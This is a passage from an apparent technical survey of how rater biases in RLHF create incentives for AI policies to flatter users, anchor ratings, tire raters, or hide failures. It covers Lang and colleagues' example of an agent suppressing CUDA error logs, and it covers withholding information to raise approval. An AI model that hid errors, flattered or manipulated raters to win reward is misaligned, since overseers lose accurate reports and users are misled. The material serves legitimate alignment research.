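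Participants made 2,400 judgements about whether claims were accurate, without looking anything up. Half of the claims were false. Wording changed how often people accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no reliable effect on true ones (p = 0.23). Framing effects appeared only among people who said they knew the topic well. Those people were also more confident and worse at rejecting false claims. Even in the original wording, they accepted 66% of false claims, compared with 52% among people who knew little about the topic.

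A p-value of 0.038 is modest evidence, and the gap between the two p-values doesn't establish that false claims are more sensitive to wording than true ones. But the pattern resembles the one for confident answers. It fits a wording bonus better than a reference point, because "widely acknowledged" gives the reader a reason to believe the claim rather than a standard for judging it.

### Anchoring as an average with an earlier value

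In the usual model of anchoring, the rater's judgement is a weighted average of the output's reward and something the rater saw first:

judgement = (1 − w) × r + w × a

Here a is the anchor and w is its weight, from 0 (the rater ignores the anchor) to 1 (the rater repeats it). A policy can change a by placing a number or a suggested verdict before the content. Suppose the flattering answer, with a reward of 1, begins with a rating of 4 for its own advice. With w = 0.5, the rater judges the answer to be worth 2.5, and it wins 62% of the time against an honest answer without an anchor.

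The anchor in this model adds a bonus of w × (a − r). The bonus is larger for worse answers because they are further below the anchor. The honest answer would gain only 1 point from the same boast, compared with 1.5 for the flattering one.

If both answers share an anchor, the w × a terms cancel and the gap shrinks to (1 − w) times its former size. With w = 0.5, the honest answer would win 62% of the time instead of 73%. A shared anchor cannot make the worse answer win more often than the better one.

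In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers' labels moved much closer to GPT-4's once they had seen its suggestions. The researchers also measured how such a shift affects a model's apparent quality. They used the workers' majority labels as an answer key and graded GPT-4 with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against workers who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same both times. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions instead.

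A system rewarded for matching reviewed labels would therefore earn much more reward by showing reviewers its answers first. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI did not remove the effect. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Workers without suggestions found 4 quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who had seen suggestions found 19.

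These figures allow a crude estimate of w. If anchored workers are a mixture of people judging for themselves and people copying the suggestion, a rise in overlap from 40% to 81–87% implies that w is about 0.7 to 0.8. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a smaller change among expert annotators, whose agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. This implies a w of about 0.5. Both estimates probably overstate the bias because some suggestions may have been good, and majority voting inflates the first estimate further.

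Neither experiment involved choosing between two AI answers, and there seems to be no published estimate of w for that task. The anchor can come from the developers' questionnaire as well as from the policy. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who first checked outputs against a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

### Fatigue as a falling β

Tired raters make more mistakes, which a model can represent by letting β fall as effort accumulates over a session:

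β(E) = β₀ / (1 + kE)

β₀ is the rationality coefficient of a fresh rater, E is the effort spent so far and k is how quickly effort takes its toll. The policy can raise E by writing answers that are longer, denser or harder to check.

Whether that pays depends on the quality of the policy's answer. Let g be the reward of the policy's answer minus the reward of its rival, so that the policy wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^−βg). The rate at which P changes with β is

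dP/dβ = g × P × (1 − P)

Since P and 1 − P are both positive, the result has the same sign as g. A lower β therefore reduces the chances of the policy's answer when it is better (g > 0) and increases them when it is worse (g < 0).

For example, if the policy's answer is two points worse than its rival, it wins 12% of the time at β = 1. With k = 1 and three units of effort, β drops to 0.25 and the answer wins 38% of the time. Exhausting the rater completely would raise this to 50%, so fatigue alone can never make the worse answer win more than half the time. A policy therefore gains from tiring the rater when its answer is worse, and from short, clear writing that keeps the rater alert when its answer is better.

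If training rewards a policy for one rating at a time, the policy benefits only from the effort that its current answer demands of the rater. It would benefit from tiring raters for the rest of the session only if its reward also depended on later ratings.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists fatigue among the factors that can make choices less reliable, but few studies measure its effect directly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less comes from ranking responses. No study seems to have tracked β over a session of comparing AI answers.

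In the nearest large experiment, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 people in the United States each labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, producing 44,550 annotations. The tweets appeared in random order, so the share marked as hateful should have stayed level through the batch, but it declined. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and about 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

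A growing tendency to answer "no" would explain the decline in both labels better than a falling β. As β approaches 0, yes-or-no answers should drift towards 50%. At the start of a batch, people marked between 28% and 35% of tweets as hateful, depending on the layout of the task, so random errors should have made hate-speech labels more common, but they became less common.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a more general formula that can accommodate such a tendency. They let the reward itself depend on the rater's state, s:

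P(A preferred to B in state s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A given s) − r(B given s)))

The preference data then reflect an average of these probabilities over all the states that raters were in. In this model, fatigue can bias raters towards a particular kind of answer, and a policy would do best by producing whatever tired raters tend to choose. That might be an answer that looks easy to approve, which is nearly the opposite of the long, demanding answer that would do best if fatigue lowered β.

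Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom caused the decline, but they could not separate this from the influence of earlier tweets because everyone who labelled a given batch saw the tweets in the same order. The effect was statistically significant in only five of the ten combinations of label and task layout. However, fifty tweets is a short session by professional annotation standards, and the effect could be stronger in a longer one.

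### How the predicted incentive changes

The table shows each model applied to the honest answer, with a reward of 2, and the flattering answer, with a reward of 1, starting from β = 1. The last column gives the flattering answer's chance of winning before and after the policy uses the strategy.

| Rater model | What the policy can move | When an influence incentive exists | What pays | Flattering answer's chance |
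|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Nothing | Never | No presentation beats another | 27% |
| Presentation bonus, b = 1.5 | Agreement, confidence | Whenever b is not zero | More of what raters like, less of what they dislike | 27% → 62% |
| Reference point, λ = 2 | Expectations | Whenever presentation can shift R | Lowering expectations of one's own answer | 18% → 62% |
| Anchor of 4, w = 0.5 | The number or verdict the rater sees first | Whenever w is above zero | A high anchor on one's own answer | 27% → 62% |
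| Fatigue, β falls to 0.25 | Effort | Whenever the answers differ in reward | Tiring the rater if one's answer is worse, sparing them if it is better | 27% → 44% |

The 62% figure appears three times only because of the values chosen for the examples. A larger bonus, a higher anchor or a lower expectation would raise the chance that the rater picks the flattering answer, and could bring it arbitrarily close to 100%, whereas fatigue can move it only as far as 50%.

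A model that represents bias only as a low β cannot describe a rater who usually prefers a flattering answer with lower reward, because no positive β gives the lower-reward option more than half of the choices. This limit applies to the approach of Horter and colleagues, who reduce β for comparisons that look biased. Reducing β can still make a learning algorithm give less weight to a suspect rating.

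### When plausible models recommend opposite presentations

Anchoring and reference points both describe how an earlier impression affects a later judgement, but in opposite directions. Suppose an answer has a reward of 2, and the policy can introduce it modestly, suggesting a value of 0, or boastfully, suggesting a value of 4. The entries show how good the answer then looks to the rater.

| Rater model | Modest introduction | Boastful introduction | Better choice for the policy |
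|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | 2 | 2 | Either |
| Anchoring, w = 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Boastful |
| Reference point, λ = 2 | 2 | −4 | Modest |

As with the raters who like or distrust confidence, both models have the same incentive diagram, so an analyst cannot tell from it which introduction to guard against.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing the two predictions. In it, 162 people worked with one of six language models on three tasks: generating an image, writing an outreach message and inventing humorous acronyms. Beforehand, a landing page described the model either accurately or as a more capable or less capable one from the same family. For instance, some people using GPT-3.5 read that they had GPT-5.

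Before starting the tasks, people who had read an inflated description of the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who had read a deflated one. After the three tasks, the first group had lowered its ratings and the second had raised them, but the gap had not fully closed. The description did not affect the quality of people's work, which depended on the model's actual capability.

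The gap narrowed with experience but kept its direction, as anchoring predicts. If the description had acted only as a reference point, the gap should have reversed, with pleasantly surprised users giving the higher ratings. However, changes in people's impressions did depend on whether the model had met their expectations and on how confident they felt working with it, not on how well they had done the tasks.

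The result suggests that boasting about a model raises its ratings. But participants rated a system they had used for some time, which is a different task from choosing between two texts. Those told that the model was its maker's best also had a reason to think well of it, so part of the difference in ratings may come from reasonable trust in a false description rather than from anchoring.

The order in which raters see items can also bias their labels in either direction. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn analysed three crowdsourced datasets and found clear evidence that, after giving one item a label, annotators can be more or less likely to give the next item the same label. In rating tasks, a poor item may raise or lower the score of the one after it. An assistant that shows users two drafts might therefore get the best ratings by putting a weak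 draft before the one it recommends, or by avoiding weak drafts, depending on the task and the raters.

Models of a rater who is both tired and susceptible to flattery can similarly disagree about the effect of fatigue. If flattery adds a bonus of 1.5 that is multiplied by β, the flattering answer wins 62% of the time when the rater is fresh and 53% when fatigue has lowered β to 0.25, so a flattering policy benefits from keeping the rater alert. If the bonus is not multiplied by β, the same fatigue raises the flattering answer's chance of winning from 62% to 78%, and the policy benefits from tiring the rater.

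Hosking and colleagues observe that annotators look for shortcuts and tend to judge by surface qualities such as fluency when checking the facts would take more effort. That makes the second version more plausible for tired raters, but nobody appears to have varied fatigue and flattery in the same experiment.

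## Incentives that arise from false beliefs and from noise

The argument that presentation cannot raise a Boltzmann rater's approval depends on the rater knowing how good each option is. Often the rater has seen only part of what a system did and must guess the rest. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand. The raters wanted the hand to grasp a ball, but they sometimes gave good ratings when it was only in front of the ball because they thought it had grasped it.

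A rater's false beliefs can create an influence incentive even if the rater follows the Boltzmann choice rule exactly. Random errors can also give an assistant a reason to control what raters see, even when their beliefs are accurate.

### A rater who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a rater who compares two runs of an AI agent. A run's true return is the total reward it earns. The rater sees only an observation of each run, such as a log file, and assigns a probability to every run that could have produced that observation. The rater's estimate, G_obs, is the average of these runs' true returns, weighted by these probabilities. It replaces the true return in the Boltzmann formula. ChatGPT's users are in a similar position when they rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it.

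A standard reward-learning algorithm assumes the rater saw everything, so it treats the rater's estimates of return as true returns. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that don't vary at random, training favours the policy with the highest average estimated return, J_obs, whereas the developers wanted the one with the highest average true return, J.

The paper measures the rater's mistakes with two quantities. A policy's overestimation error is the average amount by which the rater's estimates exceed the true returns, counting runs without an overestimate as zero. Its underestimation error is the same for estimates that are too low. Two definitions then compare the trained policy with the policy that is truly best:

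- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower J.

A policy shows deceptive inflation when it makes its work look better than it is, and overjustification when it gives up real value to keep the rater from underestimating its work. The paper compares overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything or to have a model of the rater.

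Suppose observations don't vary at random, the trained policy is not truly optimal, and the truly best policy does not maximise J_obs. The paper's main theorem guarantees that the trained policy then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof depends on one identity:

J_obs − J = overestimation error − underestimation error

Compared with the best policy, the trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side is larger. The right side can grow only if the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls. The theorem does not guarantee either failure separately, because which one occurs depends on the rewards and the rater's beliefs.

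### The hidden error message

In the paper's main example, an agent installs drivers for a graphics card, which earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. A successful installation adds 10 to the reward and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure does not appear in the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further r because the rater prefers to know about it.

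The rater sees only the log. If the log shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA, the rater assigns probability p_H to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − p_H to it having stopped after installing the drivers.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, with r = 1 and p_H = 50%. A log that doesn't mention CUDA could come from a run with a return of 1 (the agent stopped) or −5 (it hid a failure), so the rater values it at −2. A visible failure has a return of −4, so hiding the error makes the run look two points better.

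| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return (J) | Average return as the rater sees it (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore selects the policy that hides errors. The rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and half the runs are hidden failures, so the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, an example of deceptive inflation.

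When trying CUDA is worthwhile, the agent has an incentive to hide errors if p_H is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here. A rater who is 80% sure that silence means a hidden failure still rewards the agent for hiding it. The threshold does not depend on the rationality coefficient β, so the incentive would remain if the rater made fewer random errors but kept the same beliefs.

A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. If CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But a rater with p_H = 90% values the resulting log at −4.4. Trying CUDA openly has an average return of −2.5, which the rater estimates correctly, so training selects that policy. This is overjustification, because the policy gives up 3.5 points of average return to produce a log that the rater cannot misread.

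Lang and colleagues show that if the installation has any chance of success below one third, hiding errors looks better to the rater than stopping, however suspicious the rater is. This is because stopping always produces the suspicious log, while an attempt with hidden errors produces it only when the installation fails.

Both failures can occur together. In a second example, the agent installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a Python package whose installer normally reports only errors, so silence can mean success. When a simulated rater was 90% confident that silence meant success, training produced a policy that skipped NumPy. The overestimation error rose from 0 to 4.5, and the underestimation error fell from 0.25 to 0 because no successful installation was left for the rater to doubt. When the rater was 10% confident, the policy installed NumPy with a long log that the rater disliked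 reading.

The researchers trained small reward models on the choices of simulated raters to test these predictions. The switch between hiding and logging errors happened exactly where the theory predicted, and the NumPy results matched in all but four settings. These results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about how people read logs.

The problem disappears if the rater knows the agent's policy and reasons perfectly about its environment. A rater who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid errors would value a silent log at −5, and the policy's apparent value would equal its true value of 3. The paper calls this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy, so beliefs that were accurate for one version may be wrong for the next.

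### When modelling beliefs recovers the reward

Developers could instead tell the learning algorithm what the rater believes after each observation. The algorithm would then treat a good rating as evidence about the run the rater believed had happened rather than the actual run.

Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, several sets of returns may explain the ratings equally well. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. Apart from adding a constant to every return, which never affects which policy is best, it consists of changes to the returns that meet two conditions:

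1. The change averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater observes.
2. Some assignment of rewards to individual states would produce it.

If no change other than zero meets both conditions, the ratings determine the returns up to a constant.

In the CUDA example, the ratings still don't fully determine the rewards, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the ratings determine only their average reward, which is 10. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but rewards of 0 without suppression and 20 with it fit the ratings just as well. Under those rewards, hiding errors has an average return of 8 and logging them has an average return of −1.5, so the policy could learn to hide errors even though the algorithm models the rater perfectly.

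The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The rater is unsure only whether a silent log means that the agent installed NumPy or skipped it. The other logs contain enough information about the states to determine the return for skipping it, and the rating of the silent log then determines the return for installing it.

In four simulated tests across the two examples, the standard algorithm never found the best policy, while the version given the rater's beliefs found it in three. Ambiguity remained in one of those three tests, so the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the ratings lead to a worse policy than the standard algorithm does. They prove that without ambiguity, a slightly wrong model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned returns.

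Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security vulnerability, because people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events and no developer could write them all down. To get the rater's score, they multiply each feature's value by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, then add up the results.

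Suppose a rater scores several pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a vulnerability. The scores then contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, so a reward function that favours vulnerabilities can fit the scores perfectly.

Suppose the rater does spot a vulnerability in another piece of code and scores that code −4, while otherwise identical valid code scores 1. The vulnerability must then be worth −5. The algorithm can apply that value to the vulnerability the rater missed, as long as its model records that the rater missed it.

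Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater has believed they saw. Raters can therefore make mistakes, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem that matters.

This result assumes that the developer knows the rater's beliefs exactly and that raters can give numerical scores. The paper relaxes the first assumption. A different belief model also recovers the true returns if it is complete and can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows.

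Lang and Forré suggest building such a model with the internal representations of a capable AI model as the features. To represent the rater's beliefs, they would prompt the same AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might share the rater's blind spots. They call this step the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it. A model that imitates people's answers may not represent their misunderstandings internally.

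### Withholding information from a noisy chooser

An agent that hides errors gains approval while leaving the rater worse off. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant without this conflict of interest. In an assistance game, the human and the assistant share a reward function, although only the human knows it at the start. The assistant receives reward when things turn out well for the human, regardless of what the human thinks of the assistant.

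Such an assistant can have reason to reveal errors. In one of the paper's examples, CUDA installs successfully half the time and logging is off. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment gives an average reward of −0.5, so the human should not run it. The optimal assistant turns logging on so that the human can see whether the installation worked and run the experiment only if it did, which raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5.

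Emmons and colleagues define observation interference as an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same immediate reward and effect on the world. They prove that if the assistant knows nothing the human doesn't, some optimal pair of strategies involves no interference. But this result assumes that the human also acts optimally, and it can fail for a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes more random errors when options are close in value.

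Suppose someone must run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short page that indicates only which flag is better. After reading the short page, the person expects the better flag to be worth 4.

With β = 1, the person's choices work out as follows:

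| Page | Value of the better flag, as the person sees it | Chance of choosing it | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Full | 7 (half the time) | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full | 1 (half the time) | 73.1% | 0.73 |

The overall average is 3.86 with the full page and 3.93 with the short page. Knowing the exact values makes the choice a little more reliable when the gap is large but much less reliable when it is small, so the assistant does best by withholding the exact values.

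Proposition 6.3 extends this to every positive β. For each β, there is a game in which neither side has private information and the assistant must interfere with the human's observations to get the best result. The proof rescales the example, so at β = 10, for instance, the better flag would be worth 0.1 or 0.7. The proposition does not imply that withholding information is usually best.

If the values of the flags stay the same and β changes, the better page changes too:

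| β | Average value with the short page | Average value with the full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

The full page helps an unreliable person because it prevents large mistakes when the better flag is worth 7. A more reliable person rarely makes those mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are in the close cases that the full page creates. The short page is better once β exceeds about 0.77, but its advantage shrinks almost to zero as β grows and both kinds of error become rare.

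The example depends heavily on how the Boltzmann formula relates errors to the reward gap. Someone who reads that a flag is better by one point knows which flag to choose, but under the model they choose the other one 27% of the time. If people made errors at the same rate regardless of the gap, the two pages would do equally well. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual page is easier to misread because it is more complicated, but the calculation does not include its length. They leave tests with human subjects to future work.

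The researchers simulated a more complex game, in which a person chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first quality of each product, and the assistant sees only the second quality of two products. The assistant can hide up to four products, which prevents the person from choosing them. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100.

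At β = 0.01, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to making the choice itself. As β rose, hiding products became more costly because it wasted the person's own information. The rules of the game determine the average result at the two extremes:

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always chooses the best product they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
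| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Low reliability favours hiding products here, although it favoured the full page in the flag example. Hiding a product removes a bad option and conveys some of what the assistant knows, so it can help even someone who makes no random errors. In a second set of simulations, the researchers varied how many products' second qualities the assistant could see. When it saw none, hiding products only reduced the reward, and the benefit of hiding them grew as it saw more.

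### Approval and benefit can favour different pages

In the flag example, the assistant's objective is for the person to choose well, and nobody rates it. Suppose instead that it recommended the better flag and earned reward whenever the person accepted. At β = 1, the person would accept 98% of the time after reading the short page and 87% of the time after reading the full page. The recommendation is equally good in both cases, so the assistant can raise its approval just by withholding the exact values. This is an influence incentive, even though the rater follows the Boltzmann rule and has accurate beliefs.

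An assistant seeking approval for the better flag would choose the short page at every β. The approval curve flattens as the reward gap grows, so revealing the values on the full page always loses more approval when the gap is small than it gains when the gap is large. At β = 0.1, choosing the short page conflicts with the person's interests, because it lowers the average value they obtain to 2.39, from 2.60 with the full page, while raising acceptance only from 59.7% to 59.9%. If the assistant recommended the worse flag, it would prefer the full page, which at β = 1 raises acceptance from 2% to 13%.

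Influence incentives can therefore arise even when the rater is Boltzmann-rational. An analyst needs to check not only the choice rule but also what the rater sees, what the rater infers from it, and whether the policy can change either.

An assistant might shorten a page to help someone choose or to win their approval, and in the flag example at β = 1 both aims lead to the same short page. Withholding information therefore doesn't by itself show which incentive is at work. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when information is being withheld and let them override this. In the flag example, the user could then ask for the full page.

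## How a Boltzmann fit turns rater bias into reward

A rater's bias affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. A Bradley-Terry fit incorporates some biases fully into those scores. Other biases partly cancel out or leave errors that no set of scores could avoid.

### What the fit recovers

Take a rater who follows the Boltzmann formula but adds a presentation bonus, b, to each answer's reward. The log-odds of preferring A to B, meaning the logarithm of the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B, are then

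β[(r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B))]

A Bradley-Terry fit adjusts the learned rewards, r̂, until r̂(A) − r̂(B) matches these log-odds. For every answer y to a given prompt, the solution is

r̂(y) = β × r(y) + β × b(y) + constant

The constant doesn't matter, because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect training. If β does not multiply the bonus, c(y), the learned reward is β × r(y) + c(y) + constant. Either way, the fit recovers the true reward scaled by β, plus whatever bonus raters add to the answer, because the formula has no separate term for bias.

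In the short-story example, the flattering answer's true reward is 1 lower than the other answer's. With β = 1 and a bonus of 1.5 for agreement, raters still choose the flattering answer 62% of the time. The log-odds of 62% are 0.5, so the reward model scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher.

The next step is to find the policy that maximises learned reward minus the KL penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(η × r̂) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the policy starts by flattering half the time and η = 2, the odds of flattery become e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7 to 1, so it flatters 73% of the time. Under the true reward, the odds would be e^(−2), and it would flatter 12% of the time.

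| Optimisation pressure (η) | Flattery under the true reward | Flattery with a bonus of 0.5 | Flattery with a bonus of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8% | 92% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 99% |

At η = 1, the policy flatters exactly as often as raters chose flattery, and stronger optimisation exaggerates their majority preference. The effect of the smaller bonus is easier to miss because training still makes flattery rarer, but at η = 5 the policy flatters about eleven times as often as it would under the true reward.

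### Why more ratings do not help

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry training loss is a constant plus a measure of the distance between the probabilities that raters prefer each answer and the probabilities the model predicts. If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' probabilities exactly, the best fit with unlimited data does so. The model is fitted to raters' choices, which already include the bonus from their bias.

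The learned gap of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 comparisons of the honest and flattering answers, and 0.02 with 10,000. The gap would still have the wrong sign, so the extra ratings would make the developer more certain of a wrong result.

The fit absorbs a bias completely only if the bias belongs to a single answer. The bonuses for agreement and confidence meet that condition, and so does an anchor that affects only the answer containing it. In the earlier anchoring example, the fit would give the flattering answer a reward of 2.5 instead of 1. The exact condition, stated by Pukdee and colleagues, is that each answer can be given a positive weight so that, for any two answers, the ratio of their weights equals the odds of preferring the first to the second.

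A preference for whichever answer appears first breaks this condition, because the bonus depends on the answer's position. If the first answer gets an extra half point and A is truly one point better than B, raters choose A 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. If developers randomise the order, A wins 72% of the time overall, compared with 73% for unbiased raters, and the fitted gap is 0.94 instead of 1. But if developers always show one system's answers first, the fit adds the whole half point to those answers' reward.

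Balancing positions can also protect the scores when position bias varies. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model with an added term for position. The size of the position bias differed significantly between the features being judged, but allowing for those differences changed the scores by a median of only 1% of their spread.

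Biases that depend on the other option can leave much larger errors. For example, raters might prefer three equally good answers in a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 73% of the time. If developers compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the answers equal rewards and predicts 50% for every comparison, which is off by 23 percentage points however many ratings they collect.

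Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases fitting produces the closest Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If developers compared A with B more than the other pairs, A would get the highest reward and B the lowest. The choice of comparisons would then affect what the policy learns, even though the raters behaved the same way.

### A bias that comes and goes with the rater's state

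A bias can enter the reward even if raters have it only some of the time. In a simplified version of their rater-state model, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assume that a fraction f of ratings comes from raters in a shifted state, which raises the chance of choosing a particular kind of answer by δ:

average probability = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the chance of choosing that answer in the normal state. If a fifth of ratings come from strained raters who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a soothing answer, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. An exact fit to that pair gives the soothing answer 0.12 more points of reward than the other answer.

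A policy that started with an even split would give the soothing answer 56% of the time at η = 2 and 77% at η = 10. A shift that would be hard to notice in the ratings could therefore become obvious in the policy's behaviour.

The equation also separates a shared bias from correlated errors. Raters who work for the same vendor may have similar schedules and see similar material, so their ratings may rise and fall together. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not change its size.

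All these numbers are illustrative, and the mechanism is still an untested hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that raters will increasingly prefer unconditionally validating answers as they see more distressing content. Testing this would require records of individual raters, which companies rarely publish.

### When optimisation increases agreement

The short-story example has only two answers, but a language model can produce a huge number, only some of which agree with the user, and their scores vary widely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They measure a policy's sycophancy as how often it agrees with users who have stated or implied something false.

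Their first theorem gives the exact change in any behaviour after optimisation. If A is 1 for answers that agree with the user and 0 for the rest, then

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(η × r̂)) / average of e^(η × r̂)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting policy's answers. Agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers have higher exponential weights than the others. In the short-story example at η = 2, setting the honest answer's score to zero gives it a weight of 1 and the flattering answer a weight of 2.72. The covariance is 0.43 and the average weight is 1.86. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of 23 percentage points, from 50% to 73%.

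The size of the change also depends on how varied the starting policy's answers are. If 1% of its answers were flattering, the same reward model and η would raise this to only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident enough in its knowledge to give the same answer whatever the user believes is largely protected from this effect.

When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends only on which group of answers has the higher average reward. Strong optimisation can reverse it, because the exponential gives rare, very high scores much more weight. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so at η = 0.1 it rises slightly from 50% to 51%. At η = 1, the few high-scoring corrections receive most of the weight, and agreement falls to 15%. A few exceptionally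 persuasive agreeing answers could have the opposite effect.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

To connect this result to raters, Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic, B. It is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, taken over all such pairs, with answers weighted by how often the starting policy produces them. Their Theorem 4 states that if the Bradley-Terry model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, B is positive if and only if agreeing answers have a higher average learned reward than correcting ones. The proof shows that B equals the difference between these two averages. In the short-story example, B and the difference are both 0.5.

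Because B averages log-odds, it can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer more often than not. If 90% of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons and the other 10%, which are obviously terrible, win only 1%, agreeing answers win 54% of the time overall. But B is about −0.09, because a 1% win rate has log-odds of about −4.6, while a 60% win rate has log-odds of only about 0.4.

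Shapira and colleagues interpret B as a measure of systematic bias in raters. In the bonus model, however, B combines this bias with the difference in quality. In the short-story example, raters who give flattery a bonus of 0.5 have a B of −0.5, because the honest answer is one point better. A negative B therefore means that weak optimisation will reduce agreement, but the raters may still be biased.

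Theorem 5 covers preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent exactly. Let ε be the model's average error in predicting raters' choices on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. (This δ is a limit on probabilities and has nothing to do with the shift in rater state.) Agreement is certain to have the higher average reward if

B > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

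If the average error is 2 percentage points and probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, B must exceed 0.22. The bonus of 0.24 implied by Sharma and colleagues' largest effect would be just above that. When B is below the threshold for a given fit, the sign can be wrong. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32, but the fitted reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average.

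The theorems establish when agreement will be rewarded but not why raters would favour it. Raters may find an agreeing answer kinder to the user, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are an important cause, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues predict, but do not test, that reward models trained on such ratings will be more sycophantic than those trained on other people's ratings.

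### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the reward gap directly. Their prompts were factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the answers.

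Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The share was slightly higher for prompts that put more pressure on the model.

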